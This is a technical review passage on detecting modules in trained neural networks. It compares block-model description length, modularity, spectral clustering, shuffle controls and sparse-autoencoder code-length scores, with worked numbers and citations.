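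The groups shorten the list of edge positions by 17 bits, but naming them and stating the extra counts takes 29 bits. The score is therefore 11.6 bits worse with the groups than without them, which corresponds to odds of about 3,000 to 1 against groups that really exist.

That rejection is partly justified. There are 2,450 ways to halve both layers and pair up the halves. In a random graph with 32 edges and no groups, the expected number of these divisions with at least 24 edges inside the groups is 0.16, so a division this clean could occur by chance in up to about one random graph in six. Odds of 3,000 to 1 are still much harsher than that chance suggests. The score applies to one particular division and includes the bits needed to specify it, so it doesn't measure whether the graph has any groups at all.

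Doubling the width helps because it quadruples the number of possible edges while only doubling the number of labels. At these densities, grouping saves about 0.19 bits per possible edge, and each unit's label takes about one bit. The description without groups is 6.6 bits shorter at 12 units per layer, but at 16 the description with groups is 4.9 bits shorter, which corresponds to odds of about 30 to 1 in favor of groups.

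The divided network is even smaller, and its modules don't shorten this code either. Its pattern of edges takes 22.9 bits without groups and 25.2 bits when grouped by job, although no edge crosses between jobs. Grouping saved bits in the earlier tally because that description simply stated that no weight crosses, whereas the block model requires the number of edges for every pair of groups.

The score does much better on larger graphs. Yan generated three graphs with 1,000 nodes and five planted groups, and five groups scored best for each. Peixoto applied a similar score to a season of American college football, with edges joining teams that had played each other. The best-scoring division had ten groups, which closely matched the league's conferences. When Peixoto placed the same edges at random, a single group scored best, as it should.

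### The detectability threshold

Some planted groups are too weak for any method to find. *Phase transition in the detection of modules in sparse networks* (2011) analysed this for very large graphs in which each node has only a few edges. For B equal groups, Peixoto gives the threshold as

N(λ_in − λ_out) = B√k,

where N is the number of nodes, k is the average number of edges per node, and λ_in and λ_out are the expected numbers of edges between two nodes in the same group and in different groups. With two groups, this has a simple meaning. A node's average number of edges to its own group must exceed its average number to the other group by more than √k.

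Below the threshold, no method can assign nodes to two groups better than guessing, even though the graph is not completely random. A larger graph does not help, because each new node adds another label to infer but only a fixed number of edges to infer it from.

The noisy graph with 8 units per layer lies exactly at this threshold. Each unit has four edges on average, three to its own group and one to the other, and the difference of 2 equals √4. With 16 units per layer, the averages are six and two, and the difference of 4 is well above √8 = 2.8. The threshold and the description length therefore both favour the larger graph, but this agreement is only limited evidence because the theory concerns infinitely large, sparse graphs, and these are small and dense. *Asymptotic analysis of the stochastic block model for modular networks* (2011) notes that its results are exact only in the infinite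 limit, although its algorithm also works well on small networks that fit the model.

Taken at face value, the formula also shows how much stricter the compression score is than the detectability threshold. With densities of 0.55 and 0.45, groups become detectable above 200 units per layer, but including them shortens the description only at about 290. Between these widths, the edges carry some information about the groups, but the description without groups still scores better.

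For finite graphs, Young, Desrosiers and colleagues (2017), in *Finite-size analysis of the detectability limit of the stochastic block model*, test instead whether an observer who already knows the groups and densities would find the block model more probable than a random graph with the same overall density. The noisy 8-unit graph passes with an average of 12 bits in favour of the groups, and Young and colleagues prove that finite block-model graphs always pass on average. Passing is only a necessary condition for finding the groups. The result changes from 12 bits in favour to 11.6 bits against when the groups and densities are not known in advance.

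The threshold matters for neural networks because a researcher partly controls how sparse the graph is. If the density stays constant as layers widen, each unit gains edges and even weak groups eventually become detectable. But if ξ or a sparsity penalty leaves each unit with a fixed number of edges, widening the layers does not help detect them. When the number of groups is unknown, description length has a further limit, which comes from the prior. Peixoto (2012), in *Parsimonious module inference in large networks*, shows that the largest number of groups it can detect grows only as √N for a fixed average number of edges per node.

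### Searching for the groups

With 8 units per layer, there are 16,384 ways to divide the layers into one or two groups each, and a computer can score them all. For large graphs the problem is typically NP-hard, so Peixoto searches by random moves. The program picks a unit and one of its neighbours, finds which groups the neighbour's group is usually linked to, and proposes moving the unit to one of them. This works for groups with no internal links as well as for groups with many.

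The program accepts a move that shortens the description. It accepts a move that lengthens the description by ℓ bits with probability 2^−ℓ, so the search can leave a poor division. A correction accounts for moves that are more likely to be proposed in one direction than in the other. Single moves can take very long to reach a good division from a random start. Peixoto therefore starts with many groups and alternates between moving units and merging whole groups, choosing the merges that lengthen the description least. Repeating this for different numbers of groups gives a good starting point. The running time grows slightly faster than the number of edges, and researchers have used the method on graphs with up to 100 million edges.

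The search can stop at the shortest description it finds, or it can continue and sample divisions in proportion to their probability. Peixoto compares the two approaches on a network of friendships in a karate club that later split into two factions. The shortest description has no groups. Reporting only that description would hide the divisions into two or more groups, which together have about half of the total probability. One of the main ones matches the later split.

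Peixoto explains that with more than four groups, some planted divisions are detectable in principle but hidden from the search by exponentially many unrelated divisions that are almost as probable. The theoretical limit assumes that the densities are known. *Algorithmic detectability threshold of the stochastic block model* (2017) derives a separate threshold for expectation–maximisation (EM), an algorithm that has to estimate the densities along with the groups. Watanabe and colleagues use an algorithm of this kind.

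### Watanabe and colleagues' model

Their 2017 paper fits a relative of the block model to one layer at a time, extending a method by Newman and Leicht. Each group c has a share π_c of the layer's units and a profile of incoming edges, in which τ_ci is the probability that an incoming edge comes from unit i of the previous layer. A second profile, τ′, gives the corresponding probabilities for outgoing edges to the next layer. The method therefore groups units that have similar neighbours, whether or not those neighbours form groups themselves.

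EM alternates between two steps. Given the shares and profiles, it first computes the probability q_kc that unit k belongs to group c:

q_kc ∝ π_c · ∏_i τ_ci^(A_ik) · ∏_j τ′_cj^(B_kj),

where A and B record the edges to the previous and the next layer. For example, suppose a unit has edges only from inputs 1 and 2. Group X receives half its edges from each of these inputs, while group Y receives a quarter from each of four inputs. If both groups have equal shares and we ignore the next layer, the products are 1/4 and 1/16, so the unit belongs to X with probability 0.8.

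In the second step, π_c becomes the average of q_kc over all units. The new τ_ci is the fraction of group c's incoming edges that come from unit i, with each unit k weighted by q_kc. The program updates τ′ in the same way. Watanabe and colleagues ran 200 rounds from each of ten random starts and kept the result with the highest expected log likelihood.

The number of groups was chosen by hand: three per layer for synthetic data, where the method recovered three planted networks, and five for a network trained on statistics of Japanese municipalities. The likelihood could not be used to choose it, because it accounts for the group labels, through π_c, but has no penalty for the profiles. In the municipality network, five groups in the first hidden layer need up to 214 free parameters to describe 880 possible edges. The usual BIC penalty for those parameters would be about 1,050 bits, which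 is more than the 880 bits needed to record whether each possible edge is present. BIC is a crude guide here, but this is clearly not a compressed description.

Hofman and Wiggins had already explained the problem in *A Bayesian Approach to Network Modularity* (2007). The likelihood rises with the number of groups, so EM cannot determine how many there should be, and they name Newman and Leicht's method among those affected. They used variational Bayes, which replaces the single best parameter values with distributions over them, approximates the evidence and leaves surplus groups empty. On the football schedule it found twelve groups, where Peixoto's score found ten. One likely reason is that Hofman and Wiggins's model has only two densities, one within groups and one between them, so extra groups need few extra parameters. Watanabe and colleagues overlooked this work and Peixoto's when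 they wrote in 2017 that network analysis still had no suitable method of model selection.

Watanabe, Hiramatsu and Kashino (2018), in *Understanding Community Structure in Layered Neural Networks*, improve the model by treating positive and negative edges separately. A weight of at least ξ gives a positive edge, and one of −ξ or less gives a negative edge. The model now also counts absent edges as evidence. In the second EM step, the probability of a positive edge from unit i to group c becomes the fraction of the group's units that have one, again weighted by q_kc, and the same rule applies to negative edges. The model treats the two signs as independent, so it wrongly gives some probability to a weight being positive and negative at once.

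Watanabe and colleagues again chose the number of groups by hand, using ten per layer for a network that classified drawings of simple shapes and three for the other networks. In the shape network, several groups in the same layer used similar inputs or affected similar outputs, a kind of redundancy that a complexity penalty is meant to prevent. They suggest that fewer groups might describe this network better.

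The threshold ξ varied even more, from 0.3 for synthetic data to 0.005 for the shapes and 0.0005 for a network that predicted food prices. The 2017 paper suggests choosing ξ by cross-validation, but held-out error cannot be used to choose it because ξ affects only the graph, not the trained network's predictions. The choice can change the conclusions. In 2017, Watanabe and colleagues trained 300 networks and tested whether those with more clearly separated groups made smaller errors on new data. At one setting of the sparsity penalty, the correlation was −0.43 with ξ = 0.3 and 0.04 with ξ = 0.6.

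A second threshold decided which links between groups to draw, and the 2018 paper acknowledges that changing this threshold greatly changed the picture. The paper replaces those links with a measure of how strongly each group responds to each input and affects each output. Watanabe and colleagues describe the results as free of such settings, but this is true only once the groups are fixed. The groups still depend on ξ and on the chosen number.

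The 2018 paper also cites an earlier version by the same team that uses variational Bayes, which could in principle select the number of groups. The 2017 and 2018 papers show that grouping units by shared connections can give sensible results on small networks, but neither computes a description length, so they don't test the compression criterion.

### Are the edges independent?

Once the groups are known, the block model assumes that each edge is present or absent independently of the others. This assumption is doubtful for trained networks. In the training rule that Watanabe and colleagues use, each step changes the weight from unit i to unit j by an amount proportional to o_i · δ_j, apart from a sparsity term, where o_i is the activation of unit i and δ_j is the error signal at unit j. All the weights leaving a unit share the factor o_i, so a unit that is often strongly active tends to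 have all its outgoing weights changed more.

A neuron's incoming and outgoing edges also depend on each other. A neuron whose outgoing weights have all shrunk to zero receives no error signal, so the sparsity penalty shrinks its incoming weights as well. Its edges therefore disappear together, which would be unlikely if they were independent.

As a result, some units can have many more edges than others for reasons unrelated to modules, and the block model will put them in separate groups. Suppose two layers of 16 units again share 128 edges, but half of the units in the first layer each connect to three quarters of the second layer and the other half each connect to one quarter, with the connections chosen at random. This graph has no modules, yet dividing the first layer by number of edges shortens the description from 259.7 to 232.2 bits. The saving of 27.5 bits is more than five times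 the saving from the planted modules in a graph of the same size and density.

Degree-corrected block models allow for this by giving each node its own level of activity. On a network of political blogs, Peixoto finds that the plain model needs 42 groups and 89,938 bits, while the best corrected model needs 20 groups and 84,890 bits. Description length can be used to choose between the models because they encode the same graph. Peixoto reports that the correction shortens the description of most real networks, and the training rule suggests it would matter for weight graphs too.

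Degree correction does not capture every form of dependence between edges. For example, it does not account for small patterns of edges that occur more often than chance would predict. One could generate artificial graphs from the fitted model and check whether they reproduce features such as the relation between a neuron's incoming and outgoing edges. Watanabe and colleagues report no such check. Peixoto notes that good methods for judging a block model's fit in absolute terms are still missing, so a block model can have the shortest description of those compared and still describe the arrangement of the weights poorly.

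## Graph clustering without a compression score

Most attempts to find modules in the weights of trained networks have used graph clustering, which divides a graph by a measure of connectivity without modeling how the graph arose. It uses the sizes of the weights directly, so it requires no threshold ξ, although rescaling a neuron still changes the graph.

### Normalised cut and modularity

Let A_ij be the absolute value of the weight between units i and j. A unit's degree is the sum of its edge weights, and the volume of a group is the sum of its units' degrees. For a division into groups X₁, …, X_k, the normalised cut is

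n-cut = Σ_r W(X_r) / vol(X_r),

where W(X_r) is the total weight of the edges that leave group r. Each term is the share of a group's connection weight that leads out of the group, so n-cut divided by k is the average share. A perfect division scores 0, and a random assignment to k equal groups scores about k − 1. Scores for different numbers of groups are therefore not comparable.

Newman's modularity Q is the wiring score that Béna and Goodman used. It compares the weight inside the groups with the amount one would expect by chance:

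Q = Σ_r [ w_r / m − (vol(X_r) / 2m)² ],

where w_r is the weight inside group r and m is the total weight in the graph. The chance term assumes random edges that preserve every unit's degree. An undivided graph scores 0.

If every nonzero weight in the divided network counts as 1, grouping by job gives an n-cut of 0 and a Q of 1 − (0.4² + 0.6²) = 0.48, the highest of any grouping. The block model's code was shorter without these groups, so clustering is better at finding them in this tiny network.

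Layered networks can mislead both measures. Suppose a network has four layers of equal width, and every unit connects equally to every unit in the next layer. The network has no modules, but grouping the first two layers together and the last two together gives Q = 2/3 − 1/2 = 0.17. The chance term, like a block model that ignores the layers, treats edges as possible where the architecture rules them out, so this split looks better than chance.

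### Spectral clustering

Finding the division with the lowest n-cut is NP-hard. Spectral clustering solves an easier version of the problem, in which group membership can vary continuously:

1. Compute the matrix L = D − A, where D has the degrees on its diagonal, and divide each row by that unit's degree.
2. Find the k eigenvectors of the result with the smallest eigenvalues. Each eigenvector assigns one number to every unit.
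3. Use a unit's k numbers as its coordinates, so that every unit becomes a point in k-dimensional space.
4. Group the points with k-means, an algorithm that looks for k centres and assigns each point to the nearest one.

This works because an eigenvector u with eigenvalue λ satisfies u_i − (weighted average of u over the neighbours of i) = λu_i. When λ is small, each unit's number is close to the average of its neighbours' numbers, so strongly connected units lie near each other. The divided network has two eigenvectors with λ = 0, both constant within each job, so its nine units fall on two points.

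The user has to supply k, the number of groups. *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* sorts the eigenvalues and sets k at the largest gap between neighbouring ones. This rule can return a single group, but it does not specify how large a gap must be to count as evidence of modules.

### Are trained networks more clusterable than shuffled ones?

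In *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021) applied spectral clustering to image classifiers, with k = 12 in the main experiments. Their basic network had four hidden layers of 256 neurons and learned to recognise handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset) or clothing (Fashion-MNIST). After training, they pruned most of these networks, removing small weights until 90 per cent of all weights were gone. They then shuffled the weights within each layer 50 times, clustered each shuffled network and compared its n-cut with that of the unshuffled network. The table gives averages over the networks in each row.

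| Network | n-cut, trained | n-cut, shuffled | Networks below all their shuffles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, pruned | 8.88 | 9.18 | 5 of 5 |
| Digits, pruned, dropout | 8.35 | 9.25 | 5 of 5 |
| Digits, pruned, L1 penalty | 10.06 | 2.72 | 0 of 5 |
| Digits, small convolutional network, pruned | 10.46 | 10.03 | 0 of 5 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs, VGG, pruned, dropout | 6.34 | 7.98 | 5 of 5 |
| ImageNet photographs, ResNet-50 | 4.125 | 4.185 | 1 of 1 |
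| Random images, memorised, pruned | 8.75 | 9.15 | 10 of 10 |

(Dropout switches off random neurons during training, and an L1 penalty pushes weights towards zero. VGG and ResNet are standard convolutional networks, in which the units are channels instead of single neurons. ResNet-50 had 100 shuffles.)

The differences are reliable but often small. In the pruned digit networks, 74 per cent of an average group's connection weight leaves the group, compared with 77 per cent after shuffling. ResNet-50's share is 60 standard deviations below that of its shuffles, but this is a difference of only 34.4 per cent against 34.9. An earlier version of this work, *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), describes the trained networks as "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense". It also reports that five of ten networks trained on CIFAR-10 without dropout were less clusterable than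 all 320 of their shuffles.

Networks that memorised random images are the hardest to reconcile with reading clusters as modules. Filan and colleagues trained networks on 3,000 images of pure noise with random labels, which gave them no separate tasks to learn, yet they became about as clusterable as networks trained on digits. Networks that failed to learn a larger set of random images were no more clusterable than their shuffled versions. Clusterability therefore seems to come with learning of any kind, though there is some evidence that the task matters too. When networks had to add two unrelated digits shown in each image, the gap between trained and shuffled n-cuts was 0.72, compared with 0.11 when both digits were the same.

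The L1 row shows how n-cut can mislead. Its shuffled networks score far better than any trained digit network, probably because a few large weights in random positions create small groups with hardly any outside connections. Filan and colleagues had a similar problem with an L2 penalty, which shrinks large weights most. Some of those networks had an n-cut near zero because a few neurons were almost disconnected, so the researchers retrained them until the score was well above zero.

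With k = 2, none of the 40 pruned networks that Filan and colleagues tested was more clusterable than all its shuffles, probably because the best two-way cut runs between layers. Shuffling within layers preserves the total weight in each layer, so it cannot change the score of such a cut. If all surviving weights were equal in size, a cut between the first and second hidden layers would have an n-cut of 0.34, close to the 0.31 to 0.33 they report for both trained and shuffled networks.

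### Lesions and feature visualisation

In *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (2021), Hod, Filan and colleagues tested whether the clusters do anything distinctive. They used 16 clusters (32 for ImageNet networks), split each cluster by layer, and compared each piece with 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer.

The lesion test sets all weights into and out of a group to zero and measures the loss of accuracy, overall and for each class of image. Feature visualisation optimises an input image to excite a group's neurons as strongly as possible. If one image can strongly excite the whole group, its neurons probably respond to related features. In the table, 1 means that clusters did no better than random groups, and 1.2 means that the measured quantity was about one and a half times as large.

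| Network, clustered by its weights | Accuracy lost | Difference in loss between classes | Excitation by one image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 1.12 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Digits, small convolutional | 0.84 | 0.53 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG | 0.68 | 0.41 | 0.87 |
| ImageNet, VGG-16 | 1.21 | 0.79 | 1.04 |
| ImageNet, ResNet18 | 0.93 | 0.96 | not tested |

Some clusters mattered far more than random groups even where the average cluster mattered less, so Hod and colleagues recommend using the method to find groups worth studying. Few clusterings showed any specialisation in particular classes. The clearest exception was the CIFAR-10 network, where unusually many clusters were more specialised than random groups, though the average cluster was less specialised than a random group.

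Hod and colleagues also clustered neurons by how strongly their activations were correlated. In the CIFAR-10 network this raised the excitation score to between 1.33 and 1.38. But neurons that are active on the same images should be easy to excite with one image, so the higher score partly follows from how the clusters were formed. The weight-based clusters are a fairer test, and their scores are close to 1.

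### Similar inputs or similar effects

Lange and colleagues used edges to measure how similar two neurons in the same layer are. They trained 249 usable networks on MNIST, each with two hidden layers of 64 neurons, and looked for the division of each layer that gave the highest Q.

Two "upstream" measures capture how much two neurons' activations vary together across images and how similarly the neurons respond to small changes in the pixels. Two "downstream" measures capture how similarly the neurons affect the network's outputs and how much one neuron's effect on the loss depends on the other's activity. Each of the four is used with and without normalisation, giving eight measures in total.

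Clusters within each family mostly agreed, so the poor agreement was between upstream and downstream measures. These measures can differ because two neurons may detect the same stroke while one supports the answer "7" and the other counts against "0". The gap between the families was already present in untrained networks, and training reduced it only slightly. A functional module should have both its own inputs and its own effects, but these clusters generally had only one or the other. MNIST may be a poor test case, since Lange and colleagues doubt that it has a meaningful modular solution.

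Lange and colleagues had expected dropout to lower Q, but it raised Q more than any other change they tried. The number of clusters hardly changed, but the neurons within each cluster became near-copies of one another, presumably so that one can stand in when another is switched off. They suggest that this also explains the effect of dropout in Filan and colleagues' networks. A block model would have the same problem, because near-copies have similar connections and grouping them shortens the description.

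### Work since 2024

Later studies mostly use the Louvain algorithm, which moves units between groups as long as Q rises, merges each group into a single node and repeats. It is fast and does not need the number of groups in advance. Its result depends on chance, so *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities* (2025) runs it 100 times on one network and groups the nodes that most often end up together.

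Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025), in *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, found that the standard algorithm splits modules between layers. They trained small networks to steer an agent through a grid, with a penalty on long connections to encourage modules. Their version of the algorithm first leaves out the input units, then merges neighbouring groups as long as this improves a score that combines isolation from other groups with agreement with clusters computed from activations. To test a module, they replaced all its parameters with −50. In one network this cut forward and backward moves by 83 per cent, and in another it cut up and down moves by 95 per cent. These effects are much clearer than any that Hod and colleagues found, but the networks are tiny and the training favoured separation. Soligo and colleagues also set the isolation of an undivided network to zero,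 so their score is of little use for deciding whether a network has any modules.

*Transformer Connectomics* (Li, Han and colleagues, November 2026) applied Louvain to the attention heads of language models, using correlations between the strengths of the heads' outputs as edges. In GPT-2 Small, it compared the resulting clusters with the seven known roles of the 26 heads in a published circuit that works out which person a sentence refers to. Agreement was 0.37 to 0.41 on a scale from 0 to 1. The paper compares this with 0.05 for a network with random weights, but a fairer baseline is shuffling the role labels, which gives about 0.17. In Llama-3.1-8B, groups of four heads share some of their weights. On average, 79.5 per cent of such a group fell into the same cluster, compared with 68.5 per cent by chance.

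Li and colleagues choose how finely to divide the network by multiplying the chance term in Q by a resolution parameter γ, trying 16 values from 0.5 to 2, and keeping the division with the highest score. But raising γ lowers the score of every division, so the rule as they define it will always select the smallest γ, apart from errors in the search. Small values favour a few large groups, so the number of groups they report is nearly preset.

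*The Local Interaction Basis* (2024) uses directions in activation space as the graph's nodes, instead of neurons. It looks for directions that interact with few others, then searches for modules in the graph of those interactions. This could in principle recover the sum and difference in the mixed network, which no clustering of neurons can do. In two small models, the directions were easier to interpret than those from a standard method, but not in language models.

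Language models seem to have parts that specialize in different kinds of task. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) ablated the neurons needed for each of 46 named tasks in six models. Ablating neurons for one language task disrupted other language tasks by 20.4 per cent and tasks in other domains by less than 0.5 per cent. These sets of neurons would be a useful check on any clustering of the same models.

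### Groups in random graphs

The main objection to maximising Q is that it finds groups in graphs that have none. The chance term gives the weight expected within the groups of a division fixed in advance, but the search tries an enormous number of divisions, some of which score well by chance, and keeps the best. Peixoto and Kirkley (2022), in *Implicit models, latent compression, intrinsic biases, and cheap lunches in community detection*, point out that this happens even in graphs drawn from the null model that Q uses.

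The noisy two-layer graphs from the block-model section show why Q alone cannot show whether a division reflects real structure or chance. With densities of 0.75 within groups and 0.25 between them, the planted division has a Q of 0.25 and an n-cut of 0.5 at any width. The table covers only divisions into equal halves and gives the expected number that are as clean as the planted one in a random graph with the same number of edges.

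| Units per layer | Q | Equally clean halvings expected by chance | Bits saved by describing the groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.25 | 0.16 | −11.6 |
| 12 | 0.25 | 0.0006 | −6.6 |
| 16 | 0.25 | 0.00000004 | 4.9 |

Peixoto and Kirkley show how to convert Q into a description length. They treat the search for the highest Q as inference in a model where the probability of a graph A together with a division b is

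P(A, b) = e^(βQ) / Z,

with β chosen to give the shortest description. The constant Z sums e^(βQ) over all possible graphs and divisions, so it accounts for how easily a given Q can arise. When nodes have only two edges on average, most values of Q do not compress the graph at all. In denser graphs, lower values are enough.

The same calculation gives a principled way to set γ. In tests on graphs with planted groups, the usual γ = 1 produced spurious groups when the graph had few real ones, and merged real groups when it had more than about √(2E), where E is the number of edges. Choosing γ by description length reduced both errors. Peixoto and Kirkley also compared methods on more than 500 real networks from many fields. A hierarchical block model gave the shortest description for the vast majority of them.

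Filan and colleagues' shuffles address part of this objection well. The same search runs on the shuffled networks and is equally able to find accidental groups there, so a consistently lower n-cut in the trained network needs another explanation. This control can be more sensitive than description length. With 12 units per layer, a division as clean as the planted one would appear in fewer than one in a thousand shuffled graphs, yet the description is still shorter without groups. The shuffles are therefore the better choice for testing only whether the weights are arranged at random.

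But a network can differ from its shuffles without being modular, because shuffling a whole layer also evens out the units' degrees. The memorised noise shows that significant clusters need not correspond to separate functions. The shuffles also don't help to choose the number of groups. Filan and colleagues got similar results with 4, 7, 10 and 12 groups, which supports their general finding but doesn't determine what the modules are.

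### Clustering and block models compared

*Spectral methods for network community detection and graph partitioning* (2013) derives a fast approximate method for fitting the degree-corrected block model, and the resulting algorithm is identical to the one for maximising Q.

Exact fitting matters mainly in sparse graphs, which have few edges per node. *Comparative Study for Inference of Hidden Classes in Stochastic Block Models* (2012) tested spectral methods against belief propagation, which estimates group membership by passing probabilities along the edges. In some sparse graphs, belief propagation recovered much of the planted structure while the spectral methods did no better than guessing. For denser graphs, *Consistency of spectral clustering in stochastic block models* (2015) cites several proofs that spectral clustering performs well when the average degree grows faster than the logarithm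 of the number of nodes. Filan and colleagues' pruned digit networks have about 40,000 weights among 1,818 units, or about 44 edges per unit, so sparsity probably doesn't limit spectral clustering there.

All of these comparisons use synthetic graphs or ordinary network data. No published study seems to have run both a block model with a description-length score and a clustering method on the same trained neural networks. *Discovering Decoupled Functional Modules in Large Language Models* compares its method with standard clustering in language models, at several preset numbers of groups, and reports large gains. But one of its two measures is the objective its method optimises, the other is introduced in the same paper, and neither is a description length.

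Clustering is attractive mainly because it needs few explicit assumptions. It uses the sizes of the weights without modeling their distribution, and a researcher can replace weights with correlations or effects on the output without devising a new coding scheme. The tradeoff is that n-cut provides no rule for choosing the number of groups and Q provides an unreliable one. Neither can show that a network has no modules unless the researcher adds a control such as shuffling. Speed is a weaker argument for clustering. Louvain is very fast, but Peixoto's block-model search also takes time roughly proportional to the number of edges, and Soligo and colleagues consider spectral clustering impractical for large networks because it requires computing eigenvectors.

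## Scores computed on activations

Weights determine how units can influence each other, while activations record what the units do on actual inputs. Hod and colleagues clustered neurons by their activations but did not use a description length. Sparse autoencoders can provide a description length by encoding a layer's activations as features, and Bayesian network structure learning can provide one by encoding how variables depend on each other.

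### Sending activations with a dictionary

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) approximates a vector of activations as a weighted sum of a few directions, called features, from a large dictionary. Its encoder turns the activations into a list of D numbers, nearly all of them zero. Its decoder multiplies each nonzero number by the matching feature and adds the results. Researchers usually train an SAE to have a low reconstruction error and a low average number of active features, written L0.

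Minimising only reconstruction error and L0, the number of active dictionary entries, favours ever wider dictionaries. If two features are often active together, a wider dictionary can add a third direction for the pair, and those activations then need one active entry instead of two. In the extreme case, the dictionary has a separate entry for every activation in the dataset, so L0 is 1 and the error is zero. L0 cannot penalise this useless dictionary because it does not count the bits needed to specify which entries are active.

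Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, count those bits. A sender transmits the decoder once and the list of active features for every input, and a receiver rebuilds the activations to within a tolerance ε. If each nonzero number takes B bits, the features for one input take at most about

L0 · (B + log₂ D)

bits. One example is an open-source SAE for a layer of GPT-2, with L0 = 65, D = 25,000 and B = 7. It needs 1,405 bits per token, while sending the layer's 768 activations directly at 7 bits each takes 5,376. The comparison flatters the SAE, which reproduces only 93 per cent of the variance.

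Ayonrinde and colleagues give a code length of 13,993 bits for a dictionary with an entry for every possible sequence of 128 tokens. According to a discussion under the forum version of *Interpretability as Compression*, this figure multiplies the 1,999 bits for choosing an entry by the 7 bits for its strength. The formula adds them, which gives 2,006 bits. The SAE still has the shortest code of the three, but by a much smaller margin.

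The decoder is a bigger problem. In the GPT-2 example it contains 19.2 million numbers, which at 8 bits each take as many bits as the features of about 109,000 tokens. Ayonrinde and colleagues leave it out because it becomes negligible on a large dataset. That is reasonable only if the dictionary doesn't grow with the data. Choosing among a billion memorised activations takes only 30 bits, so a lookup table would easily beat the SAE if the decoder's bits aren't counted. For small datasets, Ayonrinde and colleagues measure the error on new examples, which rules out such a table.

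The penalty on width is also mild. Doubling the GPT-2 dictionary adds one bit per active feature, but the code still gets shorter if L0 falls from 65 to 62. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) also leaves out the decoder and measures code length by the number of active features, which removes the width penalty.

### Where the description length is smallest

To choose a dictionary, Ayonrinde and colleagues train SAEs of different widths and sparsities to the same error. They round the feature activations as coarsely as the tolerance allows and compute the entropy of each feature's rounded values, which is the average number of bits an ideal code would need. They then add up the entropies for each SAE and choose the one with the smallest total.

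An experiment on MNIST compared dictionaries of different widths, with a mean squared error of 0.0150. Rounding each nonzero number to about 5 bits changed the error by only 0.0001. In narrow dictionaries, most of the bits encoded the values of many active features, which looked like small fragments of digits. In wide dictionaries, more of the bits specified which features were active, and these features looked like whole memorised digits. The total number of bits was lowest at an intermediate width, where the features resembled pen strokes that several digits share.

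Strokes are sensible features for describing digits, but Ayonrinde and colleagues judged this by eye, and they trained the SAEs on images, not on a network's activations. The experiment therefore supports using the score to choose a dictionary, but it does not test whether the score finds the features a network uses.

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023) describes an experiment on synthetic data whose true features were known. The data were sparse vectors projected at random into 32 dimensions. The researchers factorised the data into a sparse code and a dictionary, trying many dictionary sizes and sparsity penalties. They counted the bits for both factors, using a 100-bin histogram of the entries in each. The best combinations of error and total bits occurred when the dictionary had the true number of features. The mean max cosine similarity between true and learned features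 was also best there. This measure is the average, over one set of vectors, of each vector's cosine similarity with the closest vector in the other set.

Anthropic presents this as a preliminary result. The data also had exactly the form that the method assumes, a sparse code multiplied by a dictionary. Anthropic suggests that a similar minimum in real activations would be significant evidence for real features, but the MNIST result does not provide that evidence.

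### When a feature should split

Wider SAEs often replace one feature with several narrower ones, which researchers call feature splitting. Ayonrinde and colleagues analyse a simple case with two on-off features, A and B. An SAE can use these two, or it can use three that never occur together: A alone, B alone, and both. The table gives our calculation from their formulas when A and B are each present on 10 per cent of inputs.

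| A and B together | L0, two features | L0, three features | Bits, two features | Bits, three features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On 1 per cent of inputs (independent) | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.938 | 0.954 |
| On 5 per cent of inputs | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.938 | 0.859 |

L0 always favours three features, while description length favours them only when the correlation between A and B exceeds about 0.16. This limits splitting, but the code has a weakness. The sender encodes every feature separately, so the only way to exploit a correlation between A and B is to add another feature.

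Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that splitting is less of a problem than it seems. They assume that every activation is an exact sum of at most K features from a fixed dictionary, and that the inputs cover all combinations of K features in sufficiently varied strengths. They prove that no well-behaved dictionary, however wide, can then manage with fewer than K active features on every input. A smaller dictionary would need at least 2K on some inputs. (They call K the description length, although it counts features, not bits.)

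Their theory also predicts that wider SAEs keep the most common features and add rarer ones. They tested SAEs with widths from 512 to 131,072 features on two models that turn text into vectors. About 70 per cent of the features recovered at width 4,096 had a match at every larger width. Some broad features disappeared as width increased and later returned, as the theory predicts. If this holds generally, choosing the wrong width mostly means missing rare features. However, the other 30 per cent lacked a match at one or more larger widths, and the theory cannot separate features that always occur together.

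### Features do not form modules

A dictionary can describe the mixed network's hidden layer with four directions and a constant. The directions represent positive numbers, negative numbers, a single switch being on, and both switches being on. Each direction may involve several neurons, so a dictionary can handle shared neurons, which a block model cannot. But the dictionary doesn't show that the first two directions belong to the absolute value and the other two to the exclusive-or, and reordering the directions doesn't change the score.

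This omission is partly deliberate, because Ayonrinde and colleagues require "independent additivity", meaning the explanation of a sum of features is the sum of their separate explanations. A more complicated decoder might compress the activations further, but then nobody could interpret one feature without considering the rest. The requirement still allows simple trees, in which a child feature can be active only if its parent is. For example, the sender can state whether a text mentions an animal and, only if it does, whether the animal is a bird.

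A tree always saves bits in their calculation, but often very few. If 10 per cent of texts mention an animal and half of those mention a bird, the tree needs 0.569 bits per text, while separate features for birds and other animals need 0.573. Trees also show which concepts include others, but not which features work together on a task, and each tree covers only one layer. The framework of Gauderis and colleagues, which Ayonrinde co-authored, goes further by including the connections between parts in the description length.

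### Scoring dependencies between variables

A Bayesian network describes how variables depend on each other. Its graph has arrows from parents to children that never form a loop, and each variable's probability distribution depends only on its parents. The variables could be the activations of neurons or SAE features, with each input to the neural network giving one example of their values.

For variables with a limited number of values, a common score is BDeu (Bayesian Dirichlet equivalent uniform). Let variable i have r_i possible values and its parents q_i possible joint settings. Among the examples, N_ij have the parents in setting j, and in N_ijk of those the variable also takes value k. The evidence for graph G is

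P(D|G) = ∏_i ∏_j { Γ(a_i) / Γ(a_i + N_ij) · ∏_k Γ(b_i + N_ijk) / Γ(b_i) },

with a_i = α/q_i and b_i = α/(r_i q_i). The function Γ extends the factorial to fractions, so Γ(m) = (m − 1)! for whole numbers. The equivalent sample size α sets how strongly the prior favours even probabilities.

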